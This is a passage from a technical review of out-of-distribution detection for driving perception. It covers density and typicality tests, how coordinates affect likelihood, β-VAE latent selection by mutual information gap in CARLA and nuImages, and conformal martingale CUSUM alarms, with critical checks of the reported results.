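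This "typicality" test also reduces the image to one number. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty* (Osada, Takahashi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the five-dimensional code (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0), which is at exactly the expected distance but looks nothing like five independent random draws. In Bomatter and colleagues' experiments, a typicality test trained on CIFAR-10 reached 79.0% on SVHN but only 42.1% on photographs of faces.

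The noise test described earlier checks whether the numbers in the whole code are independent and normally distributed. It raised the AUROC to 94.6% on SVHN and averaged 85% over the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, compared with 59% for likelihood. Fog remained difficult, at 64%.

Kim and Yoon instead add noise to each image before computing its likelihood with a flow. A separate pretrained network measures how similar the image is to the training images, and less similar images get more noise. The method worked about as well when they gave the flow only the noise. The useful information therefore came from the similarity measure rather than from the flow's density for the image.

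### The choice of coordinates

Researchers disagree about whether a better density model would solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues, whose impossibility result is described above, blame poorly fitted models for the observed failures. If training images and OOD images never overlap, a perfect model would give every OOD image a density of zero. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, reply that even slight Gaussian noise makes the density non-zero everywhere. They also argue that low density is a poor definition of an anomaly, because density depends on how the data is represented.

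Their argument rests on the change-of-variables formula. If f is an invertible function and y = f(x), then

p_Y(y) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

The density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f squeezes them together. For an image with many pixels, the determinant of the derivative matrix replaces f′(x).

Suppose an image is a single pixel with a stored value x between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Image files often store something close to the square root of the light intensity, so the intensity is roughly x². Let the training density be p(x) = 1.5√x. To get the density of the intensity, we divide p(x) by 2x, the derivative of x². The table compares a dark image with a bright one on three scales.

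| Scale | Density at x = 0.04 | Density at x = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value, x | 0.30 | 1.35 |
| Cumulative probability, x^1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Light intensity, x² | 3.75 | 0.83 |

A detector that flags the 5% of training images with the lowest density would flag the darkest images (x below 0.136) if it used stored values, and the brightest (x above 0.966) if it used light intensities. Both versions use the exact true density and receive the same information. On the middle scale, every image has the same density, so neither a density test nor a typicality test could distinguish any of them from the rest.

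Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, a detector should classify an input the same way after any continuous, invertible change of coordinates. Density tests fail this requirement because, for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, some change of coordinates makes the density equal to that score at every point. This change only needs to alter one coordinate of x.

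Fixing the overall distribution doesn't make density a reliable test either. In two or more dimensions, one can exchange the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Knowing that a network's codes follow a standard normal distribution is therefore not enough to identify anomalies by their density, because many different assignments of images to codes would produce the same distribution.

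Le Lan and Dinh accept the objection that nobody scrambles images on purpose to mislead a detector, but they point out that camera settings, image processing and downsampling all transform the data, often in ways that the engineers don't fully understand. Their argument shows that someone would still have to choose the coordinates even if the model's errors were corrected. It doesn't explain why Glow assigns high density to images of house numbers in particular.

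### Whether condition variables escape the problem

Probability density still depends on the choice of coordinates when generative factors replace pixels. Le Lan and Dinh say that this dependence can remain even when a representation has few dimensions, contains only relevant information and gives each meaningful variable its own axis.

Take rainfall r in millimetres per hour, and suppose its training density is e^(−r). Switching to inches multiplies every density by the same constant, so the ranking stays the same. Switching to ln r multiplies the density by r, which does change the ranking:

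| Rainfall | Density over r | Density over ln r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 mm per hour | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 5 mm per hour | 0.007 | 0.034 |

Heavy rain is more anomalous than an almost imperceptible drizzle when rainfall is measured on an ordinary scale, but less anomalous on a logarithmic scale. An engineer would reject the second ranking, but only by using knowledge about driving that the density does not contain. Choosing generative factors and their units can supply such knowledge. These factors have an advantage over pixels because people can inspect and debate a scale for rainfall.

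Densities over a small number of variables may also cause fewer problems in practice. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a flow's likelihood on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 columns. Its average AUROC was 85.8%, the highest of 14 methods. They attribute the difference from images to lower dimension and weaker correlations between variables. However, they count a failure only when most of the competing methods do better by a non-trivial margin, so a dataset on which likelihood does worse than chance may not count as one. A table of weather and machine readings is more like these datasets than like an image, though the result doesn't show that the table's units are well chosen.

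### Tests that do not depend on the coordinates

A support test checks whether an input lies within the support, the set of values that can occur in training. The result doesn't depend on the scale used, because an invertible change of scale cannot make a possible value impossible. If training covered precipitation from 0 to 50%, then 60% is outside the range on any scale. The test can detect shifts to unseen values, but it misses changes in how often familiar values occur. It is also hard to apply to raw images, because noise makes almost any pixel pattern possible.

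**Likelihood ratios.** A ratio compares the training density with the density under a stated alternative, q(x). A change of coordinates divides both by the same factor, which cancels:

p_Y(y) / q_Y(y) = p_X(x) / q_X(x)

The KL divergence is an average of the logarithm of such a ratio, so it does not depend on the coordinates either.

A plain density test is a likelihood ratio test with an unstated alternative. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that likelihood is the best possible score if the OOD data are uniformly distributed. But data that are uniform over stored pixel values are not uniform over light intensities, so this assumption depends on the choice of scale. *Dynamical uncertainty geometry for nonlinear transport* (2026) makes the same point outside OOD detection. It measures density relative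 to an explicit reference, and a different reference can change the ranking.

Generative factors offer a practical way to state the alternative. If the generator p(x | z) is the same in training and in use, then

p_test(x) / p_train(x) = E_train[ p_test(z) / p_train(z) | x ]

The right-hand side averages the conditions' ratios over all the conditions that could have produced the image. In the earlier example of rain becoming more common, the ratios were 5 for rain and about 0.56 for dry weather. If the training model gives an image an even chance of showing rain, the image's ratio is therefore about 2.8. Engineers must still guess p_test(z). *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, warns that methods that assume a form for OOD data succeed only if that form is realistic.

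The probability that rainfall exceeds 20 mm per hour does not depend on the scale used to describe rainfall. Someone must still choose which region of values triggers an alarm, and an alarm for heavy rain needs a different region from an alarm for unusually little rain.

### Generative detectors for changed conditions

Some later detectors keep the generative model but replace or supplement the plain likelihood. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CovariateFlow, a detector for changes in fine image detail. A blur filter splits each image into a smooth part x_L and the remaining detail x_H, and a normalizing flow models p(x_H | x_L), the distribution of the detail given the smooth part.

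The detector then computes the log-likelihood and the size of its gradient with respect to the input. It measures how far each lies from its training average, in standard deviations, and adds the two distances. In the experiments, likelihood detected noise well but missed blur, while the gradient did the reverse.

The researchers trained on clean images and tested on corrupted versions at five levels of severity. CovariateFlow with the combined score had an average AUROC of 74.9% on CIFAR-10-C, with 19 types of corruption, and 72.3% on ImageNet200-C, with 15. Its log-likelihood alone gave 58.3% and 25.5%. The combined score also improved ordinary Glow, to 69.3% and 64.5%, so much of the gain came from the score rather than the new network. Even with the combined score, CovariateFlow's false positive rate was about 60% on both datasets at a true positive rate of 95%. Its design also relies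 on the smooth part of the image keeping its usual distribution, which nightfall would change.

Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, try to identify the kind of shift as well as detect it. Their method, DISC, uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. DISC adds several levels of noise to an input, denoises each version, and compares the noisy and denoised images on pixel values, visual structure, texture and frequency content. It combines the results into one vector. A standard anomaly detector, fitted only to vectors from training data, then computes the OOD score.

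For CIFAR-10, the OOD sets were flipped, partly blacked-out and adversarially altered images, butterflies, and handwritten digits. DISC's average AUROC was 82.6%, slightly below the 84.2% of the best simple distance score. For ImageNet, where the OOD sets included corrupted images and other image collections, DISC's average was 74.0%, compared with 65.3% for the best standard score.

DISC also identified the type of OOD data with 71.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 62.0% on ImageNet, using a small network trained on labelled examples of each type. Without labels, clustering reached 51.2% and 47.8%. Combining the outputs of all the standard detectors gave 70.8% on CIFAR-10 but only 33.7% on ImageNet.

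Jaziri and colleagues motivate the long vector by extending Zhang and colleagues' proof to show that a single score can fail to separate two different OOD distributions from each other, as well as from the training data. The same reasoning applies to a vector if different images can share it, so more measurements reduce these failures without eliminating them. The OOD types in these experiments are whole datasets or kinds of image alteration, and telling butterflies from blacked-out images is quite different from attributing an alarm to rainfall or brightness.

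Other recent evidence is less encouraging about methods that use only normal training data. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* compares many OOD and anomaly detectors, including a flow-based one, on four datasets with covariate shift. Without supervision, the detectors had limited ability to detect the shifts, particularly when the new images were close to the training data.

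## Learning the condition variables from images

A β-VAE can give a detector a few numbers to check instead of pixels, but training doesn't label its latent dimensions. Engineers still have to choose a network, work out which dimensions respond to which condition, and discard the rest. Researchers at Vanderbilt University and Nanyang Technological University developed a procedure for this in two stages, first with a separate network for each condition and then with one network for all of them.

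### A separate network for each condition

Sundar, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Multi-Label Datasets using Latent Space of β-VAE*, used nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 real driving scenes. Each scene lasts 20 seconds and comes with a short description of conditions such as time of day, weather and traffic.

For their time-of-day detector, they trained a set of β-VAEs on 1,000 daytime images in which all other conditions could vary. They tried values of β from 1.0 to 1.9 with 5, 10, 20 or 30 latent dimensions, and kept the networks with the lowest training loss. They then ran these networks on a validation set that also contained night images and looked for a large reconstruction error, because a network specialised in daylight should reconstruct night images poorly. The shortlisted networks all had similar errors, and the final choice was the one with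 the lowest average KL divergence, which had β = 1.8 and 30 dimensions.

To save computing time, the detector uses only one of the 30 dimensions. For each dimension, Sundar and colleagues computed the average KL divergence from the standard normal separately for the training and validation images. They picked the dimension with the largest difference between the two averages. The detector flags an image when the KL divergence in that dimension exceeds a threshold, which they set at a percentile of the training values. They built detectors for traffic and pedestrians in a similar way.

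| Detector | Threshold (percentile of training images) | Familiar images flagged | Changed images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 75th | 1% | 95% |
| Traffic | 70th | 10% | 74% |
| Pedestrians | 92nd | 0% | 100% |

These results look better than they are. A threshold at the 75th percentile flags 25% of the daytime training images by construction, so a false-alarm rate of 1% suggests the 100 familiar test images, apparently from a single scene, were unusually easy. The designers also used night images to choose the network, dimension and threshold, so they needed examples of the change they wanted to detect.

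The traffic and pedestrian detectors also used the same images, with light traffic and no pedestrians for training and heavy traffic with pedestrians as the changed condition. The 100% figure for the pedestrian detector therefore can't show that it responds to pedestrians rather than cars, and none of the networks reconstructed the pedestrians. The description of the traffic detector is also inconsistent: the network selected in the text has five dimensions, but the results come from the fifteenth dimension of a network with 30.

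### One network and partitioned training data

Ramakrishna and colleagues replaced the separate networks with a single β-VAE trained on all the data. They also changed how they match dimensions to conditions, using variation within the training range instead of comparing familiar images with changed ones, so this step needs no OOD images.

It does need labels. The first step is to divide the training data into partitions, each containing images in which mainly one factor varies. A clustering algorithm groups images whose labels agree on everything except that factor, and the partition is the union of these groups. In CARLA, the researchers could set the conditions themselves. They generated eight scenes of 750 images each, or 6,000 images in total:

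| Scenes | Precipitation | Brightness | Partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | None |
| 3 | 5%, 40%, 50% | 0% or 10% | Rain |
| 3 | 0% or 5% | 9%, 25%, 40% | Brightness |

They trained the network on 4,000 of the images and held back the other 2,000 as a calibration set for the alarm.

The detector can attribute an alarm only to rain or brightness because only those factors have partitions, although it may still detect other changes. Sun angle and cloudiness could not have partitions because they were fixed at 90° and 25% in every scene. The road segment varied but had no partition either.

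The dataset is also less varied than it seems, because its thousands of training images cover only a handful of weather and lighting settings. The simulated car moved at 0.5 metres per second and recorded 13 images a second, so each scene lasted about 58 seconds and covered about 29 metres of road.

### The mutual information gap

The next step is to choose β and the number of latent dimensions, n. Ramakrishna and colleagues chose the combination with the highest mutual information gap (MIG), a measure of disentanglement that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, introduced. For K known factors z₁, …, z_K and latent dimensions c₁, …, c_n, it is

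MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [ I(c_a; z_k) − I(c_b; z_k) ] / H(z_k)

I is mutual information, which here measures how much knowing a latent dimension reduces uncertainty about a factor. For each factor z_k, c_a is the dimension with the highest mutual information and c_b is the one with the second highest. H(z_k) is the factor's entropy, the most mutual information any dimension could have with it. Dividing by H(z_k) keeps the score between 0 and 1.

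Suppose rain has three equally common levels, so its entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. If one dimension identifies the level exactly and the others carry no information about it, rain contributes a score of 1. If the best dimension carries 0.6 nats of information about rain and the next carries 0.5, the score is 0.1/1.10, or about 0.09. If two dimensions both identify the level exactly, the score is 0. A low MIG can therefore mean either that no dimension carries much information about the factor or that the two most informative dimensions carry similar amounts.

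Chen and colleagues used the gap rather than the highest value alone because a code can mix its factors. If two dimensions each mix rain and brightness, both may be fairly informative about rain, which reduces the gap. But encoding two factors in a single dimension doesn't reduce the MIG. If one dimension identified every combination of rain and brightness and the others contained nothing, the MIG would be 1, yet that dimension would respond to both conditions and couldn't be used to tell them apart.

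### Searching for a network

The evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is the training objective and the obvious alternative to the MIG, is a poor guide to β. The KL penalty is never negative, so for any given network a larger β can only lower the objective, and the best achievable value occurs at the smallest β in the search range. Two of the three ELBO searches that Ramakrishna and colleagues ran did select β = 1.0.

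Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good detection. *Mitigating the reconstruction-detection trade-off in VAE-based unsupervised anomaly detection* (2026) compared 12 β-VAEs, with β from 0.1 to 100 and 20 to 256 latent dimensions. The least constrained networks reconstructed healthy images best but were worse at detecting anomalies.

Computing the MIG for one combination of β and n requires training a whole network, so the number of trials matters. Ramakrishna and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which starts with a few random combinations and fits a statistical model to their scores. The model predicts the MIG of every untried combination, along with its uncertainty. The search then tries the combination with the largest expected improvement over the best so far, updates the model and repeats. They compared this with random search and with a full grid:

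| Search | Maximum trials | Time | Best MIG | β | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 360 | 182 hours | 0.0017 | 1.4 | 30 |
| Random | 50 | 20 hours | 0.00032 | 1.5 | 40 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 50 | 14 hours | 0.0018 | 1.4 | 30 |

Bayesian optimisation found the same combination as grid search in less than a tenth of the time. That combination is at the lower end of the search range of 30 to 200 dimensions, so a smaller code might have scored higher.

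### Matching dimensions to conditions

With the network chosen, Ramakrishna and colleagues rank its 30 dimensions separately for each partition:

1. For every pair of consecutive images in a scene, they compute each dimension's KL divergence from the standard normal and take the absolute difference between the two images.
2. They average these differences over the scene.
3. They compute how much this average varies between the scenes of the partition.
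4. They keep the dimensions with the highest variance. The number to keep is a human judgement, and for CARLA they chose four.

| Rank | Rain partition (variance) | Brightness partition (variance) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L2 (0.09) | L25 (0.16) |
| 2 | L25 (0.06) | L0 (0.09) |
| 3 | L0 (0.05) | L20 (0.07) |
| 4 | L29 (0.02) | L2 (0.07) |

Together, the two lists contain five dimensions, L0, L2, L20, L25 and L29, and the detector's score is the average of their KL divergences. To attribute an alarm to a factor, the detector uses only the top dimension in each list, L2 for rain and L25 for brightness. If one dimension responded to two correlated factors, the method would attribute the alarm to both.

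The listed settings suggest that rain was constant within each training scene. If so, the differences between consecutive images, which this ranking uses, don't directly measure the effect of rain. A dimension whose KL divergence was exactly 1 nat in light rain, 2 in moderate rain and 3 in heavy rain would indicate the rain level perfectly, but its consecutive differences would all be zero and the procedure would rank it last. The procedure instead ranks dimensions higher if they fluctuate more from image to image in some conditions than in others, perhaps because raindrops move across the picture.

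The lists also overlap. L2 has a variance of 0.07 for brightness, not far below its 0.09 for rain, and L25 ranks second for rain. Ramakrishna and colleagues expect this, saying that the top dimensions in a partially disentangled code will mostly be the same for every partition. They use "partial disentanglement" to mean a separation between informative and uninformative dimensions. That separation is useful for detection, but attribution requires separating the factors from each other, which shared dimensions make harder. Even so, L2 and L25 each responded mainly to their own condition in the CARLA test scenes.

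The matching happens after training, so training itself does not tie L2 to rain. Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2022), in *Out of Distribution Reasoning by Weakly-Supervised Disentangled Logic Variational Autoencoder*, object that a different dimension may encode the factor at test time. They use weak labels during training to set which dimension encodes each factor, and continued this approach in *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees* (2025).

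### What the selection contributes

Ramakrishna and colleagues tested several versions of the design on one familiar scene and two changed ones, each with 260 images. They measured the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of OOD images that the detector finds).

| Tuned for | Network (n, β) | Dimensions used | F1 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
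| MIG | 30, 1.4 | 5 selected | 96.98% | 74 ms |
| MIG | 40, 1.5 | 5 selected | 80.75% | 79 ms |
| ELBO | 30, 1.0 | 5 selected | 95.83% | 75 ms |
| ELBO | 30, 1.0 | All 30 | 85.89% | 379 ms |
| ELBO | 30, 1.2 | 5 selected | 94.90% | 75 ms |
| ELBO | 30, 1.2 | All 30 | 89.73% | 397 ms |
| ELBO | 40, 1.0 | 5 selected | 84.65% | 79 ms |
| ELBO | 40, 1.0 | All 40 | 68.96% | 489 ms |

The best design, which used selected dimensions of a MIG-tuned network, had an F1 score of 96.98% and took 74 milliseconds per image. The ELBO-tuned network with all 30 dimensions scored 85.89% and took 379 milliseconds. Most of the difference in score came from selecting dimensions. Selecting five dimensions in the same ELBO-tuned network raised its score to 95.83% (third row), and switching to the MIG-tuned network added only about one more point. Selection also raised the scores of the other two ELBO-tuned networks,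 by about 5 and 16 points.

Most of the improvement in F1 thus came from discarding dimensions, and an ordinary VAE with β = 1.0 did almost as well as the best β-VAE. A one-point difference on three short scenes is too small to show that tuning for the MIG helps.

The MIG-tuned network has a larger advantage on a second measure, "minimum sensitivity", which is the detector's lowest recall across two scenes, one where rain increases and one where brightness increases. It was 96% for the MIG-tuned network and 63% for the ELBO-tuned network with the same number of selected dimensions. Selecting dimensions lowered the ELBO-tuned network's minimum sensitivity from 73% to 63%. However, Ramakrishna and colleagues swap the formulas for precision and recall. This doesn't affect the F1 score, which treats the two alike, but it makes it unclear whether the minimum sensitivities measure missed detections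 or false alarms.

The speedup matters because the simulated car receives a new image every 77 milliseconds, so a detector that takes 74 milliseconds can just keep up, while one that takes 379 falls behind. It is hard to say how much of the speedup comes from the method itself. The encoder computes all 30 dimensions in one pass even if the detector uses fewer, and the KL divergence of each takes only a few arithmetic operations. Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues reported 88 milliseconds with all 30 dimensions and 74 with nine in an earlier work-in-progress version, *Efficient Multi-Class Out-of-Distribution Reasoning for Perception Based Networks*. The fivefold difference in the later paper is therefore probably due largely to how the researchers programmed the later stages of the detector.

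### Disentanglement scores close to zero

The best MIG in the CARLA experiments was 0.0018, so by this measure the network had almost no disentanglement. For a factor with three equally common levels, this score means that the most informative dimension had only about 0.002 nats more information about the factor than the second most informative, out of a possible 1.10.

β-VAEs rarely come close to 1 even on simple images, but they usually score higher than this. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) trained six kinds of VAE on five datasets, with three random starting points for each. A β-VAE with β = 4 and ten latent dimensions had an average MIG of 0.169 on the 3D Shapes images described earlier and 0.118 on dSprites, a set of simple white shapes. On CelebA, a collection of photographs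 of celebrities, it fell to 0.007, which is still about four times the CARLA score. The random starting point also made a large difference. On dSprites, the standard deviation across the three runs was 0.078, so the MIG of one trained network is weak evidence about the merits of its β and n.

Differences in the third or fourth decimal place may also be noise. Ramakrishna and colleagues estimated the MIG from 500 samples per latent dimension and averaged five estimates. For comparison, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) used 10,000 data points and sorted the values of each dimension into 20 bins.

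With a small sample, chance alone can produce a higher MIG than the best score in the CARLA search, 0.0018. Suppose that 30 independent dimensions contain no information about a factor with three equally common levels, and that we estimate their mutual information with the factor from 500 samples each, sorted into 20 equally full bins. By a rough calculation, the best dimension would lead the second-best by about 0.005 nats on average, giving an MIG of about 0.004. Averaging several such estimates would not remove the effect, because the gap between the top two dimensions is never negative. The estimator in the CARLA experiments may be more precise than this one, but 0.0018 is too close to zero to be convincing evidence of disentanglement. The score is also unstable. In the earlier version of the work, Ramakrishna and colleagues used the same β = 1.4 and n = 30 with different training images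 and obtained an MIG of 0.000072, 25 times lower.

The detector can reach an F1 score of 97% with a near-zero MIG because detection doesn't require disentanglement. The average over five dimensions will rise if any of them reacts strongly enough to the new conditions, even if each reacts to rain, brightness and the road together. However, the low MIG casts doubt on the claim that L2 represents rain and L25 represents brightness. The evidence for that claim is the variances in the two lists and a few test scenes.

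### Where the informative dimensions lie

Ramakrishna and colleagues also describe what a partially disentangled code should look like. They plot each latent dimension's mean and log-variance, and write that when β is above 1, the informative dimensions stay close to 0 on both while the uninformative ones move away.

This can't be right if it means that the informative dimensions match the prior on every image. A log-variance of 0 is a variance of 1, and a dimension with mean 0 and variance 1 for every image carries no information. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) call dimensions with a mean near 0 and a variance near 1 "passive" and note that the decoder ignores them. "Active" dimensions, which affect the reconstruction, have variances far below 1.

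Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, give a bound that shows how little a nearly passive dimension can transmit. If a dimension's variance σ² is the same for every image, the information that its samples contain about the image is at most

½ ln(1 + Var(μ)/σ²)

where Var(μ) is the variance of the mean across images. With σ² = 1 and Var(μ) = 0.01, the limit is about 0.005 nats. An active dimension with σ² = 0.01 and Var(μ) = 1 can transmit up to 2.3 nats.

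In the work-in-progress version, Ramakrishna and colleagues correctly wrote that informative dimensions have a higher KL divergence from the standard normal and that uninformative ones have a divergence close to zero. The later statement seems to swap the two groups.

The mistake does not affect the selection procedure, which never uses a dimension's position on the plot. A dimension that always matches the prior has a KL divergence of zero on every image, so all of its consecutive differences are zero and it can't reach the top of either list. However, a dimension could match the prior on every training image and move away from it only under unfamiliar conditions, which would make it very useful for detecting them. The procedure would never select this dimension because it ranks dimensions by their variation within the training data.

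Across 180 trained models, Clapham and colleagues found that passive dimensions often still contained traces of the generative factors. A separate classifier could recover these traces from the means after correcting for their small scale, but a detector based on KL divergence can't use them. For example, if a dimension has a variance of 1 and a mean that moves between −0.01 and 0.01 as the rain changes, its KL divergence never exceeds 0.00005 nats and is the same at both extremes, because the formula squares the mean.

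### Real road images

Ramakrishna and colleagues also tried the method on a small part of nuImages, a dataset of 93,000 road images derived from nuScenes. They used four training scenes and made one partition for traffic and one for pedestrians. The traffic partition contained images with one to five vehicles and images with more than five, and the pedestrian partition used the same ranges for pedestrians. Images with no vehicles or no pedestrians were treated as OOD.

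The best network had β = 1.1, 30 dimensions and an MIG of 0.0006, a third of the CARLA score. The procedure kept four dimensions and assigned L9 to traffic and L22 to pedestrians. The detector flagged 65 of the 70 images in the changed scene, but the researchers call the results preliminary and describe several difficulties in obtaining them.

The labels mainly cover foreground objects, such as cars and pedestrians, and don't include measured values like "40% precipitation". Before the team could form partitions, someone had to process the labels and manually set the cutoff between "medium" and "high" traffic.

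The method needs scenes that differ mainly in one factor, preferably one that changes gradually. On real roads, several conditions often change at once, and the researchers struggled to find long sequences from similar roads in similar weather. Their familiar test scene had only 30 images. In a simulator, they could repeat the same drive with more rain. Covering ten conditions at three values each, with one shared baseline, would require 21 matched drives, which would be hard to arrange with real weather.

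The nuImages sequences contain time gaps, and even outside those gaps the camera recorded only two images per second. A car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour moves about four metres between images, compared with about four centimetres in the CARLA experiments. The ranking procedure relies on differences between consecutive images, so on real roads much of the difference it measures comes from the changing view rather than the condition of interest.

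Background details such as trees, traffic lights, shadows, reflections and glare all take up space in the latent code. Sundar and colleagues had already found on nuScenes that when the background varied a lot between scenes, information about it spread across all the latent dimensions. They could not reliably find a dimension for traffic or pedestrians, and increasing the code to 100 dimensions did not help. This fits the earlier point that a limited code can leave out whatever affects few pixels, such as a distant pedestrian. Nightfall changes almost every pixel, and time of day was the easiest of the three conditions to detect.

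## Turning the learned variables into an alarm

Ramakrishna and colleagues use the encoder's means and variances to compute a KL-divergence score for each image, rank that score against scores from familiar images, and add up the evidence over successive images. They took most of the procedure from *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020), which used a VAE's reconstruction error as the score. KL divergence can be computed without running the decoder, which reconstruction error requires.

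### From one image to an alarm

The score s is the KL divergence from the standard normal, averaged over the set D of selected dimensions (five in the CARLA experiments):

s = (1/|D|) Σ_{i∈D} ½(μ_i² + σ_i² − ln σ_i² − 1)

A score of 3, say, means little by itself, so the detector compares it with the scores of n calibration images that the network did not train on. The conformal p-value is the fraction of them that score at least as high:

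p = (number of calibration scores ≥ s) / n

If 100 of the 2,000 calibration images score as high as the new one, p is 0.05. A small p-value means an unusual image.

One unusual image is weak evidence, so the detector combines the last 20 p-values in a mixture martingale:

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ ε p_i^(ε−1) dε

*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a martingale of this kind as the capital of someone betting that the data have changed. Each new p-value p multiplies the capital by εp^(ε−1). With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.71. If the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for familiar images, the factor averages 1. The integral averages over all values of ε, so nobody has to choose one.

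Finally, the logarithm of M goes into a cumulative sum (CUSUM), which starts at zero:

S_{t+1} = max(0, S_t + ln M_t − ω)

Subtracting ω keeps the sum S near zero until ln M stays high for a while. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold τ. Ramakrishna and colleagues set ω = 14 and τ = 100 after several trial runs. To identify the cause of a shift, they run the same steps on L2 alone for rain and on L25 alone for brightness, with ω = 18 and τ = 130.

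M depends only on the product of the p-values, so it is easy to calculate some examples:

| The last 20 p-values | ln M |
|---|---|
| All 0.5 | −2.1 |
| Nineteen of 0.5 and one of 1/2001 | −1.3 |
| All 0.05 | 16.3 |
| All 1/2001 | 88.9 |

The formula fails if a p-value is zero, which happens whenever an image scores higher than every calibration image. M is then infinite, and it stays infinite until that image leaves the window. The usual correction, which Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *CODiT*, use, counts the new image as one of the calibration images:

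p = (number of calibration scores ≥ s + 1) / (n + 1)

Here the 1 is added to the count, not to the score, so with 2,000 calibration images the smallest possible p-value is 1/2001. A single extreme image then barely changes ln M, as the second row of the table shows.

The settings also determine how quickly the detector can raise an alarm. Suppose every p-value is 0.5 until the conditions change and 1/2001 afterwards. The sum then passes 100 after the 13th changed image. If the p-values after the change are 0.05 instead, ln M settles at 16.3, only 2.3 above ω, and the alarm takes 63 images, or nearly five seconds at 13 images a second.

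### What the KL score misses

The score assumes that familiar images lie close to the standard normal. *Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform* (2021), which implemented this kind of detector, gives the reason: training minimises the KL divergence of the training images. But training must also preserve enough information to reconstruct them. The average divergence over the training images splits into two parts, as *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* (2020) sets out:

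E[D_KL( q(c | x) ‖ p(c) )] = I(x; c) + D_KL( q(c) ‖ p(c) )

I(x; c) is the information the code carries about the image, and q(c) is the distribution of codes across the training set. A code that carries a lot of information therefore has a high average score on familiar images.

In a single dimension, a training image with μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.2 scores about 2.25. If the encoder detects no familiar features in a changed image and returns the prior, μ = 0 and σ = 1, the score is 0. Every calibration image scores at least that high, so the changed image gets a p-value of 1, the least anomalous value possible. The score also doesn't depend on the sign of μ. If all the training images have μ = 1.5 and the changed ones have μ = −1.5, with the same σ, their scores are identical. Flagging unusually low scores as well as high ones would fix the first problem but not the second.

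Fog may be a real example. Kaur and colleagues tested the β-VAE detector on simulated CARLA drives, training on clear daytime weather and adding other conditions with image-editing software. Its AUROC was 97.5% for snow and 95.6% for night but 41.0% for fog, worse than guessing. Fog hides detail, so the encoder may have had less to encode and output a distribution closer to the prior. The likelihood scores described earlier also performed poorly on fog.

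Vasilev, Golkov and colleagues (2018), in *q-Space Novelty Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, compared the KL score with the distance from a new image's mean code to the nearest training code. In one experiment, they trained on nine of the ten handwritten digits in MNIST and treated the tenth as unfamiliar. In another, they trained on brain scans of healthy people and looked for multiple sclerosis lesions.

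| Score | AUROC, average over ten digits | AUROC, digit 5 unfamiliar | AUROC, average over three brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the standard normal | 45.7% | 14.4% | 79.6% |
| Distance to the nearest training code | 81.2% | 87.6% | 87.1% |

The KL score was below 50% for six of the ten digits, though it was slightly better than the distance for digit 8. Vasilev and colleagues tested new classes and lesions rather than changed operating conditions, and they used every latent dimension. Selecting dimensions might help, but the score would still miss out-of-distribution inputs that the encoder maps close to the prior.

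### Fitting a model to the training codes

Measuring the distance to the nearest code means storing all the training codes and searching them for every image. A less demanding alternative is to fit a probability density to the codes and flag images whose codes have low density. On the brain scans, Vasilev and colleagues averaged the Gaussians of all the training images, which gave an AUROC of 85.2%, between the other two scores.

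Whether the alarm detects a changed image depends on the shape of the density. Suppose half the training images have a mean code of −1.5 and half have 1.5, all with σ = 0.2, and a changed image has a mean code of 0 with the same σ. Its KL score is 1.13, half that of the training images. A single Gaussian fitted to the training codes would also miss it, because the Gaussian's peak is at 0. A mixture of two Gaussians, one for each group, would flag it.

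Jacob and Diao (2025), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series across Heterogeneous Domains*, call such gaps "holes in the aggregated posterior", which are regions where the prior density is high but training codes are rare. They trained VAEs on measurements from Spark, a system that processes data on clusters of computers, and scored each code by its negative log-density. For the VAEs with a fixed standard normal prior, scoring with a Gaussian fitted to the training codes gave clearly better results than scoring with the prior. The choice between the fitted Gaussian and the prior mattered less when the network learned a Gaussian mixture as its prior.

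They wanted to find faults while ignoring differences in settings and workload, which is nearly the opposite of detecting changed conditions. So they separated out the part of the code that varied with those differences and scored only the rest. They also found that methods that modelled the training data more precisely reacted more to a new context. This sensitivity was a nuisance for them but would be useful for detecting changed conditions.

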